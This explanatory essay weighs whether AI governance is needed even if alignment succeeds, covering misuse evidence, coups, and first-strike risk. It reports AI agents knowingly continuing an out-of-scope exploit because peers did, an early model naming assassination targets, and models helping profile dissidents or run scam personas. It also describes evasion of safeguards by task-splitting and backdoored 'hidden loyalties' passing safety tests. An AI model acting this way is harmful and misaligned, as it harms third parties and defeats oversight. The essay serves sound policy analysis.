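# Can Governance Make Even Aligned AI Safe? Competition, Careless Developers and the Limits of Policy

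## The argument and its terms

AI governance is the set of company policies, laws and international agreements that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI alignment is technical research on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intended. Both fields respond to the worry that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, but people in these fields disagree about how much of that danger each field could remove. Some argue that governance would still be necessary even if alignment research fully succeeded, because an owner could use an obedient AI to do harm and a less careful company might still build a disobedient one. Others reply that no policy will hold if it costs companies a lot of money.

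### Aligned with whom?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) recounts a recent hacking incident that shows what a lack of alignment looks like. It involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. AI agents recognized that the attack was unintended but carried on. One agent's output described the exploit as "outside intended scope", then justified continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

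Even if researchers learn to prevent that kind of thing, it still matters whose goals the AI pursues. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call an AI aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. This is intent alignment. Value alignment is alignment to what is good for people in general, even against the operator's orders. An intent-aligned AI would help its operator build a bioweapon if told to, but a value-aligned AI would refuse.

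Commercial chatbots fall in between, because the company and the customer are different parties. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out that companies mostly align their systems with themselves. This usually makes no difference to the customer, because the company wants to please them, but the company also imposes limits. They relay a tester's account of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, before it was trained to be harmless. When the tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and supplied names. The model was doing what its user wanted, but OpenAI never meant to release that version.

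Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that if an AI's goals match those of a particular group, nothing in its goals protects anyone outside that group, and a member can use it against them. But if the group includes every being whose interests count morally, there is no purely conceptual reason to think that alignment invites misuse, meaning harm done by people who direct an AI towards it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes that alignment is itself a question of governance, which includes whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this.

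Full value alignment would therefore address much of the worry about harmful owners, but intent alignment is more likely to come first. Value alignment requires a settled view of what is good for everyone, whereas intent alignment requires only that an owner has wishes, and the people paying for the work tend to prefer AI that follows their own. *Alignment is not enough* doubts that developers would build value-aligned AI even if they could. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that solving intent alignment first could leave humanity in more danger than before. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or outdoes people at nearly all intellectual work; x-risk is existential risk.) This is why the argument for governance concerns intent alignment.

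### Developers and the rules on them

A frontier developer is a company or state project building AI at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and California based its own on computing power. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the state's law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning.

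Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights (the trained numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. Safeguards on an open-weight model are optional in practice. Guest and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a person with the weights could realign a copy as they wished for hundreds of dollars on consumer-grade hardware. The developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

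Constraints on all this come at three levels.

Company policy is the easiest kind of governance to produce. A company writes its own policy and can rewrite it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Such a framework typically consists of if-then promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Some of these promises are also conditional commitments in the sense that they apply only if competitors make or keep a similar promise.

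Laws bind even developers who would have made no voluntary commitments. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires developers of advanced AI to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Bengio and colleagues found that only a few jurisdictions had such laws and that most risk management was still voluntary.

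An international agreement is the only one of the three that could bind both American and Chinese developers. Both governments, among many others, acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 that frontier models could do catastrophic harm, but the declaration placed no duties on any developer. A binding agreement would also need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying. *Alignment is not enough* suggests an extreme version in which a council of major states keeps an AGI locked and each state holds part of a secret key, so that the AGI runs only for uses they all approve.

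### The argument for governance

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An aligned AI can do great harm for a harmful owner.
2. Several developers will reach dangerous levels of capability.
3. Those developers differ in how careful they are.
4. Competition lowers the care they take.
5. Therefore technical success by one developer does not make the world safe, and only rules that bind all of them could.

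This list contains two routes to disaster, and either is enough to show that one developer's success leaves the world unsafe. One is a harmful owner, who could cause disaster even without rivals. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the AI works for. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that anyone who believes a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity should also believe that an owner with an aligned AGI could, since the power comes from the capability and both have it.

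The other route is a careless rival. *Alignment is not enough* describes a hypothetical company, "Onus", that announces an AGI with a certificate of alignment. A competitor might be only months behind. If Onus has found a method that works on every model, however capable, and doesn't reduce performance, the competitor has little reason to refuse it. According to the essay, a more limited method is more likely, one that certifies a model only up to some level of capability. Every competitor then has a commercial reason to push past that level, where the guarantee no longer holds.

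Premise 4 expresses the familiar fear of a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut precautions step by step to gain an advantage. Formal race models describe this mathematically. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see this danger in the contest between the United States and China, but they also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the strength of the pressure to cut precautions depends partly on what governments choose to do, and is less inevitable than premise 4 suggests.

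Even if every developer aligned its AI, that would not be enough to make AI safe. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) describes a future in which AGIs that faithfully follow orders spread to more and more owners until a disaster occurs.

The argument is weakest in its claim that only binding rules can solve the problem. Its four premises support the claim that one developer's success is insufficient, but they don't rule out other remedies. A developer with a long lead might hold the others back. Defence might also prove easier than attack even when both sides have similar AI (the offence–defence balance), which would limit the damage from careless or hostile projects. Defending the full conclusion requires further arguments against both possibilities.

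### The counterargument

The reply is short: rules that cost money and speed will be blocked, weakened or ignored.

Commercial pressure is the influence that revenue, investment and rivals' releases have on companies and on the governments that regulate them. A rule that changes what companies do will probably cost them money, which gives rich companies a reason to fight it or to shape its wording and enforcement to suit themselves. Shaping rules in this way is called regulatory capture. In a small example from California, the governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California Assembly committee's analysis describes its successor, SB 53, as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Commercial pressure can also affect governments without any lobbying. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to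 win the race with China.

The counterargument is compatible with premises 1 to 4 and relies on premise 4, since the competition that makes developers careless also makes them resist rules. People who cite competition to show that governance is needed therefore have to explain how governance would survive it. Sceptics also have a difficulty to address, because if they are right about policy and the premises are also right, the danger has no remedy, which is a poor reason to carry on as before. Most of the practical disagreement is about how much a rule can burden developers before competition defeats it, and whether a rule light enough to survive would do any good. Both sides can cite SB 53, sceptics because the bill was narrowed and supporters of governance because it passed.

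### Would either one be enough?

Some participants in the debate think that either solved alignment or competent global governance would mostly suffice without the other.

The governance half of this argument is easy to accept. A world able to coordinate on such a scale could choose not to build AGI for as long as it liked and stop anyone who tried, which is consistent with every premise above.

The dispute is over the technical half. Its defenders expect that, if the technical problem were completely solved, the people first in control of an AGI would mostly be researchers at large companies, decent enough to aim it at something good for everybody. They grant that an aligned AI could serve a harmful owner but deny that the first owner will be harmful, which would make premise 1 matter little. They must also deny premise 2, or at least hold that the later developers arrive too late to matter.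 A related argument against premises 3 and 4 is that a company that fails to apply a working alignment method endangers itself as much as anyone, so self-interest will keep every developer careful.

Trust in the researchers is hard to sustain, mainly because executives, boards and governments usually have the last word. *Alignment is not enough* observes that a state could seize the system on grounds of national security, and that company leaders usually rose by pursuing narrow aims with great energy, which is poor evidence of restraint. The essay also considers the hope that the AGI could design its own governance. It argues that people would distrust a plan that came from an AGI, and that preventing seizure in the meantime would probably require force or the threat of it. The strength of this objection depends on how persuasive an AGI could be by honest means, which the essay treats as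 unknown.

The argument that self-interest will keep developers careful fails because of what Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley. A developer will not release a system that is very likely to cause a catastrophe, because the developer would suffer too. If the system becomes somewhat safer, the expected profit outweighs the risk to the developer, but the risk to everyone else, who gets little of the profit, is still too high. Partial progress in alignment can therefore lead a developer to release a dangerous system that it would have held back had the system been less safe.

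"Mostly suffice" also assumes that either alignment or governance is nearly perfect. If alignment is only partly reliable and the rules have gaps, each has to make up for the other's failures.

### The chance that at least one fails

A little arithmetic shows why the number of developers matters. Suppose each of n developers has a chance p of causing a disaster over some period, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the rest. A single developer avoids disaster with probability 1 − p. All n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is therefore

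1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of five developers has an independent probability p = 10% of causing a disaster, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 41%. Nobody has measured p, and the values below are illustrative.

| Chance per developer | 1 developer | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
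| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

If one of the five developers at 10% solves alignment completely, rules out misuse as well, and keeps the method to itself, the total risk falls only from 41% to 34%, because the other four are still at 10%. If instead all five reduce their risk to 1%, the total falls to 5%. When some developers are more careful than others, each has its own p, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

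Treating the developers' failures as independent is a simplification. Developers use similar techniques and read the same research, so a flaw in a common method could cause them all to fail together. If the five developers at 10% only ever failed together, the chance of at least one failure would be 10%, though any failure would involve all five. If no two ever failed together, the chance would be 50%. The 41% figure, which assumes independence, is towards the upper end of that range. Separately, competition can raise every developer's p at once. An early accident might or might not frighten the other developers into stopping.

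The same calculation applies to repeated use of a single system. A fault that occurs on average once in a million uses has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million independent uses. Großmann argues that this calculation understates the problem, because rare failures can spread through copying and interaction, and because competition may favour systems that cut corners. The agent that justified its hacking by what its peers were doing did not fail independently of them.

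There may also be harms that no single developer or system causes, which the formula leaves out. Großmann cites an experiment in which Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. Organisations of several such agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so these studies establish the risk for today's imperfect systems but not for the perfectly aligned ones that the argument assumes.

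## An aligned AI in the wrong hands

The argument for governance starts from the premise that an aligned AI can do great harm for a harmful owner. That owner could be an ordinary user, who rents access to a model that a company runs and monitors. It could be a thief, who takes a model, or access to one, without permission. Or it could be a controller, such as a company's chief executive or a government with its own models, who is entitled to use the system and also decides its safeguards. Developers aim most safeguards at users, and most of the evidence is also about users, although a controller could do far more harm.

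### How companies try to stop harmful users

A company that runs a model on its own servers can put several barriers in a user's way. Refusal training gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. Classifiers, separate programs that read the traffic, block conversations on forbidden subjects even if the model would have answered. The company also monitors accounts over time for patterns that no single conversation would reveal, and bans offenders. It may also limit access by turning away customers in certain countries, or by reserving its most dangerous capabilities for people whose identity and employer it has checked.

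Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how well these barriers worked between December 2025 and August 2026. Almost all the cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most capable ones. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building phishing tools, but it refused less consistently once the group split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

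In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where the company does not sell. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began sending the platform's biology questions to more permissive models. One company's safeguards therefore protect the public only to the extent that other companies have similar ones.

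Safeguards can limit the damage from misuse. A researcher working on bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, weaker models with lighter safeguards, because classifiers on the stronger models block that kind of work. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help. But in two cases involving venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through by design, because the same research could produce medicines. Anthropic concluded that it could offer such capabilities safely only to users it had vetted.

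Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common misuse is, and they leave out any misuse the company did not detect. Anthropic does not consider the biology cases signs of an imminent threat. States have also used commercial models for hacking. Anthropic reported that in September 2025 a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to target about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them.

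### How much the models help with biology

How much this matters depends on how much more a person can do with a model than with a search engine alone, a difference researchers call uplift.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last weeks. The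 models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested how much they could help, not how well the safeguards work.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance, to 2.6.

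The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

Bad advice explains part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the chat logs and laboratory notebooks from a task in which participants had to join pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that the rest lacked practical skill. But many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used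 the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so as many as 41% of those with a workable plan finished the task. The 2026 models tested in the paper no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants.

Models from the same period gave much more help with work done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Participants could choose among models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Despite the models' safeguards, nine in ten reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm. The samples were small, with ten people doing all the written and multiple-choice work.

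If models can now supply a sound plan, the main obstacle left for a novice is practical skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on that obstacle, because the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. No test of this kind gives the probability of an attack, and this gap is the main subject of Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The evidence supports modest laboratory uplift from mid-2025 models and gives good reason to expect more from current ones.

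### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to police than virology because charities and political campaigns do it legally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about a neutral topic. They tested six models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

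| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI seems to have won because it wrote more. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

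In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised average donations by 21 pence over the control group, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations. The participants were also volunteers in a paid study, and their policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which is more attention than most campaigns can expect. A propagandist would need to reach people repeatedly. AI makes that cheap, but the experiments did not test whether repetition makes the effect last.

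### Thieves

Some thieves steal only access to a model. Criminals with suspected ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an API key, a code that lets a company's software use a paid AI model. Anthropic found that they used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The model's refusals and classifiers still apply to these thieves, but their activity appears under the key owner's name.

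A rival can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba ran such a campaign between May and July 2026, using thousands of fraudulent accounts for more than 151 million exchanges with Claude. The safeguards do not carry over to the copy. In Anthropic's research, distilled models could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges had little to do with either.

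Stealing the weights would be worse. The thief would be as free of safeguards and monitoring as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Intent alignment is no defence and might make the stolen copy more useful, since a model that reliably follows instructions would follow the thief's. Preventing the theft depends on computer security and the people who guard the servers.

### Rulers who no longer need people

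The barriers against users and thieves don't stop the people who set them up from misusing the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a political contest rely on the same few models, the developers can sway the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) go much further and argue that AI could let a very small group seize a country, even an established democracy. They note that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, leak, strike or change sides, and a plotter who cannot win over enough of them will fail. But AI may eventually be able to do their jobs. An AI workforce could also be loyal to one person in a way no army has been, because its developer can build the same loyalty into every copy. Once such systems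 held enough important posts, a small group could take power without persuading anyone. It could also keep power more easily, since strikes would no longer stop essential work.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could insist on military and government AI that puts the leader's commands above the law, and cite foreign competition as a reason to hurry. The head of an AI company could secretly tell the company's AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass their safety tests, spread into government and the armed forces, and build the same loyalty into their successors. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable system to themselves and use its advantage in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking before anyone else had a comparable system.

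All of these plots need an AI that reliably does what the plotters want. Someone who doubted its obedience would hesitate to hand an army over to it, because it might keep the power for itself. Solving intent alignment would remove that reason to hesitate.

A case in Mali shows how AI can reduce the number of people a government has to rely on, though nobody has staged such a coup. Anthropic found that a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant, had used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitored about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks and could compile a file on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform ran on the client's own computers with local AI models, so the ban did not stop it. A larger team would have included more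 people who might have objected or gone to a journalist. The service still needed a willing consultant, and it needs human agents to act on the files, so this is far from a case of a ruler who can do without people.

The coup argument is weakest on physical force. AI can already write software and compile files, but it cannot yet do most of what soldiers and police do. As long as that is true, a plotter needs some people with weapons to obey, and they might refuse. How long this check lasts depends partly on what armed forces choose to buy.

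Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for companies and governments. Developers should give their models rules against helping with coups or inserting hidden loyalties, and should have outsiders test whether the models follow them. Auditors should examine the models, the training data and the code. A company's internal security should hold even against its senior executives, and Anthropic has likewise recommended that safeguards bind a company's CEO. Several independent bodies should have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them alone. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

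These measures work only if someone other than whoever controls the AI can enforce them. An executive can rewrite a company's rules, and a president who oversees the AI companies might be the person planning the coup. Wider access also increases the risk of theft, because every additional body that holds a powerful system is another target. The proposals are most convincing as a way of making companies, legislatures, courts and armed forces check one another. If a single regulator did the auditing, whoever controlled that regulator would pose the same risk.

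### Would a value-aligned AI refuse?

The main objection to premise 1 is that it assumes the wrong kind of alignment. A value-aligned AI would refuse to help with a coup, whoever gave the order. Today's models already do this to some extent. Anthropic found that Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two units with ties to Iran's security agencies, but went on to help with much of their surveillance software.

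The online essay *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that any method able to aim an AI at universal flourishing could aim it at anything else, so solving the technical problem would still leave a person or group to choose the AI's goals. The author doubts that governments, companies or the general public would choose well. The author would prefer a small group of altruistic people with a grounding in philosophy, probably from the author's own community, but admits that power-seekers could take over that community as easily as any other.

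A commenter on the essay replied that AI trained on human writing might absorb human values and so be hard to aim at arbitrary goals. This protection seems weak in current models. A contractor in China, probably working for government clients, told Claude to play a government analyst, and Claude wrote briefings that catalogued dissidents as threats to political stability.

Developers also have reasons to prefer obedience. A defence ministry, for instance, would be reluctant to buy a system that might refuse an order during a war because of values a private company had chosen. Safety is another reason, because developers cannot yet be sure what values their training has produced, and mistakes are easier to fix in a model that accepts correction.

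Good values also help little when an AI cannot see what it is being used for. In two weeks of April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. To refuse this kind of job, the AI would need to know much more about its customers' business, and many honest customers would object to that. In a few conversations, however, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway.

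The hardest problem arises when the AI and its operators disagree. If an AI can overrule the people in charge of it, they may be unable to correct it when its values are wrong. From outside, an AI refusing to let a tyrant change its values could look the same as one refusing to let an honest engineer fix a mistake. One compromise is an AI that may decline to take part in something but never resists being shut down or retrained, like a conscientious objector who refuses to fight but does not sabotage the army. This would work well against ordinary users, who cannot retrain the model, but a controller could retrain it until it complied. The AI's refusal can restrain a controller only if governance gives somebody else a say over retraining.

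### A lawful order

The objection is strongest when orders are plainly criminal, but a government can entrench itself legally. Suppose a party wins a fair election with enough seats to change the constitution. It lowers the retirement age for judges, which removes a third of the highest court, and moves the running of elections from an independent commission to the interior ministry. Both changes pass by the proper procedure. The ministry then tells its AI to process the retirements, draft new election rules and redraw the constituencies as far as the law allows. Each task is lawful, but together they could make the government very hard to vote out.

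An intent-aligned AI would do the work, and so would an AI whose rule against helping with coups covered only illegal acts. A value-aligned AI would have to decide whether the plan was bad enough to refuse. It would have good reason to refuse, since a fair election may be the voters' only chance to undo what the government has done. But the same laws could repair a democracy if a new government needed to remove judges whom a corrupt predecessor had installed, or take elections away from a commission that had rigged them. To tell these situations apart, the AI would have to judge the ministers' motives and predict how they would use their new powers, and a mistaken refusal would mean that a company's product had overruled the voters.

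Human officials also have to choose whether to obey, but each decides separately. Some would comply, some would resign, and a few would leak documents or go to court. Copies of one AI would probably all decide the same way. If they all obeyed, the government would meet none of the resistance that usually slows such plans. But if they all refused, whoever trained the AI would have a veto over elected ministers.

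It would be better to leave the judgement with people. The AI could do the routine work but wait for approval from officials outside the ministry before taking any step that affected the courts or elections. It could also keep a record open to judges and the opposition. Ministers could not switch these requirements off themselves. This would bring back some of the resistance without asking the AI to decide whether the government deserved to stay in power. But a party with enough seats to change the constitution could repeal the requirements too, by the same lawful procedure.

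## Many aligned AIs with opposed owners

Suppose nearly everyone who controls a powerful AI is decent, and each AI does what its owner wants. Such a world could still be dangerous if the owners fear one another, because any of them might attack before somebody else does. The danger depends on the number of owners and on whether attacking is easier than defending.

### Herd's argument

Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches a pessimistic answer in four steps:

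1. The first AGIs will follow their owners' orders.
2. Nobody will stop other people from getting AGIs of their own.
3. The number of owners will therefore grow, and any of them could secretly prepare an attack.
4. Whoever attacks first will probably win, so sooner or later somebody will attack.

Herd's reasons for the first step are much the same as those that make intent alignment likely to come before value alignment. The second step assumes that AI improves fairly gradually, so an early AGI would have no quick, clean way to halt rival projects. Its owners would have to sabotage those projects and then monitor the world for new ones. They might not dare to try, because the attempt could fail or start a nuclear war.

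In the third step, the AGIs become able to improve themselves. An owner could tell its AGI to hide, make itself more capable and develop new weapons until it had one that worked. Herd doubts that better network security would prevent this, because the AGI could prepare somewhere the defenders were not watching.

Unlike decent owners, a ruthless owner would not hesitate to give such an order. The worst owner is therefore the most likely to strike first and take control of the future, even if all the others are decent.

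One commenter saw a conflict between the second and fourth steps. If a first strike can defeat everyone, the leading project could have used the same power earlier to stop AGIs from spreading. If nothing can stop new AGIs from appearing, the winner of a first strike cannot stay in control. Herd replied that stopping the spread might be possible but bloody, so decent people would put it off until a worse person acted. This reply resolves the conflict, but it makes the conclusion depend on who is willing to use force as well as on the technology. Herd later decided that the first groups with AGI probably would try to stop the others, despite the risk. Herd also thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AIs could coexist for a time, though not indefinitely.

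### When does striking first pay?

The fourth step is easier to examine as a game. Two owners, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or strike, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative numbers for how good each result is, first for A and then for B.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A strikes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by striking and 3 by holding back. If B strikes, A gets 1 by striking and 0 by holding back. Striking is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both strike and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises whenever each side prefers a successful surprise attack to peace, peace to mutual war, and mutual war to being the only victim.

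People who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can often cooperate, because each can punish a betrayal in the next round. Herd assumes there is no next round because the victim of the first strike never recovers.

A decent owner, however, would probably prefer peace to conquest. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth only 2 to each owner. A now wants to hold back if B will, and to strike only if B will strike. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If A thinks B will strike with probability q, holding back is worth 3(1 − q) to A on average, and striking is worth 2(1 − q) + q. Holding back is better as long as q is below 50%. Two decent owners who trust each other therefore stay at peace, but a rumour that convinces one of them that the other will probably strike could start a war that neither wanted.

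Trust becomes harder as the number of owners grows. Suppose that no owner wants to conquer the others, that each decides independently, and that a single attack ruins every owner who held back. With nine owners, A is better off holding back only if each of the other eight has less than about an 8% chance of attacking. With a hundred owners, that limit falls to about 0.7%.

The game changes again if the victim can answer any strike with one that ruins both sides, because then nobody gains by striking first. Strong defences have a similar effect, because an attacker who expects to fail does better to stay at peace, even if it wants to rule the world. The two sides therefore face a prisoner's dilemma only if an attack is likely to succeed and the victim cannot retaliate.

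### Nine owners or a hundred

An attack might also come from an accident, a fanatic or a reckless new leader, without anyone carefully weighing the payoffs. Suppose each owner has an independent 0.5% chance of attacking in any year. With nine owners, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.995^9, or about 4% a year. With a hundred owners, it is about 39% a year. Over a decade, the chance is about 36% with nine owners and more than 99% with a hundred.

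Herd accepts that the standoff among the nine states with nuclear weapons resembles this scenario. None of them has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. They have had these weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each state had had a 0.5% chance of attacking in each of its years, the probability of no nuclear attack so far would be only about 8%. The true annual chance has probably been lower, although the world may have been lucky. This is the best evidence against Herd's pessimism, especially since several of these states are bitter enemies and not all their leaders have been decent.

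But deterrence among nine nuclear states depends on conditions that AI may not meet. A country that lost its cities could still fire missiles from submarines, and its enemies know this. Bomb material is also hard to make, which has helped treaties keep the number of owners small. AI models are easier to spread, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore disagree about which was stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its computers.

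AI might even weaken nuclear deterrence. Some analysts fear that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that states could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, a nuclear state that lost a conflict between AIs could still retaliate, which would give Herd's first striker a strong reason to hold back. But even unfounded fears are dangerous, because a government that expects a first strike may fire early in a crisis.

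Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. A government that hides its role, or a private owner with no territory to threaten, would be much harder to deter than a nuclear state. But Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help countries monitor arms agreements and make promises they could not break. Such promises could free those countries from the prisoner's dilemma altogether.

### Attack and defence

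Whether an owner gains by striking first depends mostly on the offence–defence balance. If most owners are decent, together they will have most of the computing power. They can examine their own systems from the inside and share what they learn, while an attacker usually has to work from outside and in secret. When they fix a flaw in a widely used program, no attacker can exploit that flaw on machines that install the fix.

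A commenter on Herd's essay argued that an aligned superintelligence would at least have to block unaligned ones. If the public accepted this, the commenter would say the balance favours defence. If the public objected, the AI would have to fight the people it was protecting or let the dangerous projects continue.

Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes, argues that attackers have the advantage and that somebody would need to stop rival AIs in advance under two conditions. First, the conflict must settle on a kind of weapon that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side. Second, it must be possible to develop and use that weapon cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks both conditions are likely because of adverse selection, meaning that the attacker chooses the weapon. If good defences would stop nine kinds of attack out of ten, an attacker will use the tenth, so defenders could be ahead in most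 technologies and still lose.

Steve Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by considering misaligned AGIs that attack before society has secured its networks. Herd finds that scenario less likely, expecting AGIs to follow instructions and their first owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks. But Byrnes's concern about timing also applies to human attackers, because defences that would take ten years to become strong enough are of little use against an attack next year.

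Adverse selection is a serious problem for defenders, but it does not guarantee that the attacker will find a weapon good enough to win. Defenders can search for the same weaknesses, and they may find the tenth kind of attack first. Herd's attacker must also do much more than cause damage, because any surviving rival could strike back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that showing AI could cause severe disruption is much easier than showing it could cause extinction. An argument that AI could cause extinction would also have to explain why people scattered across the world could not survive and recover.

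### Cyber security in 2026

Computer security is the best test so far, because attackers and defenders already use similar AI. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models.

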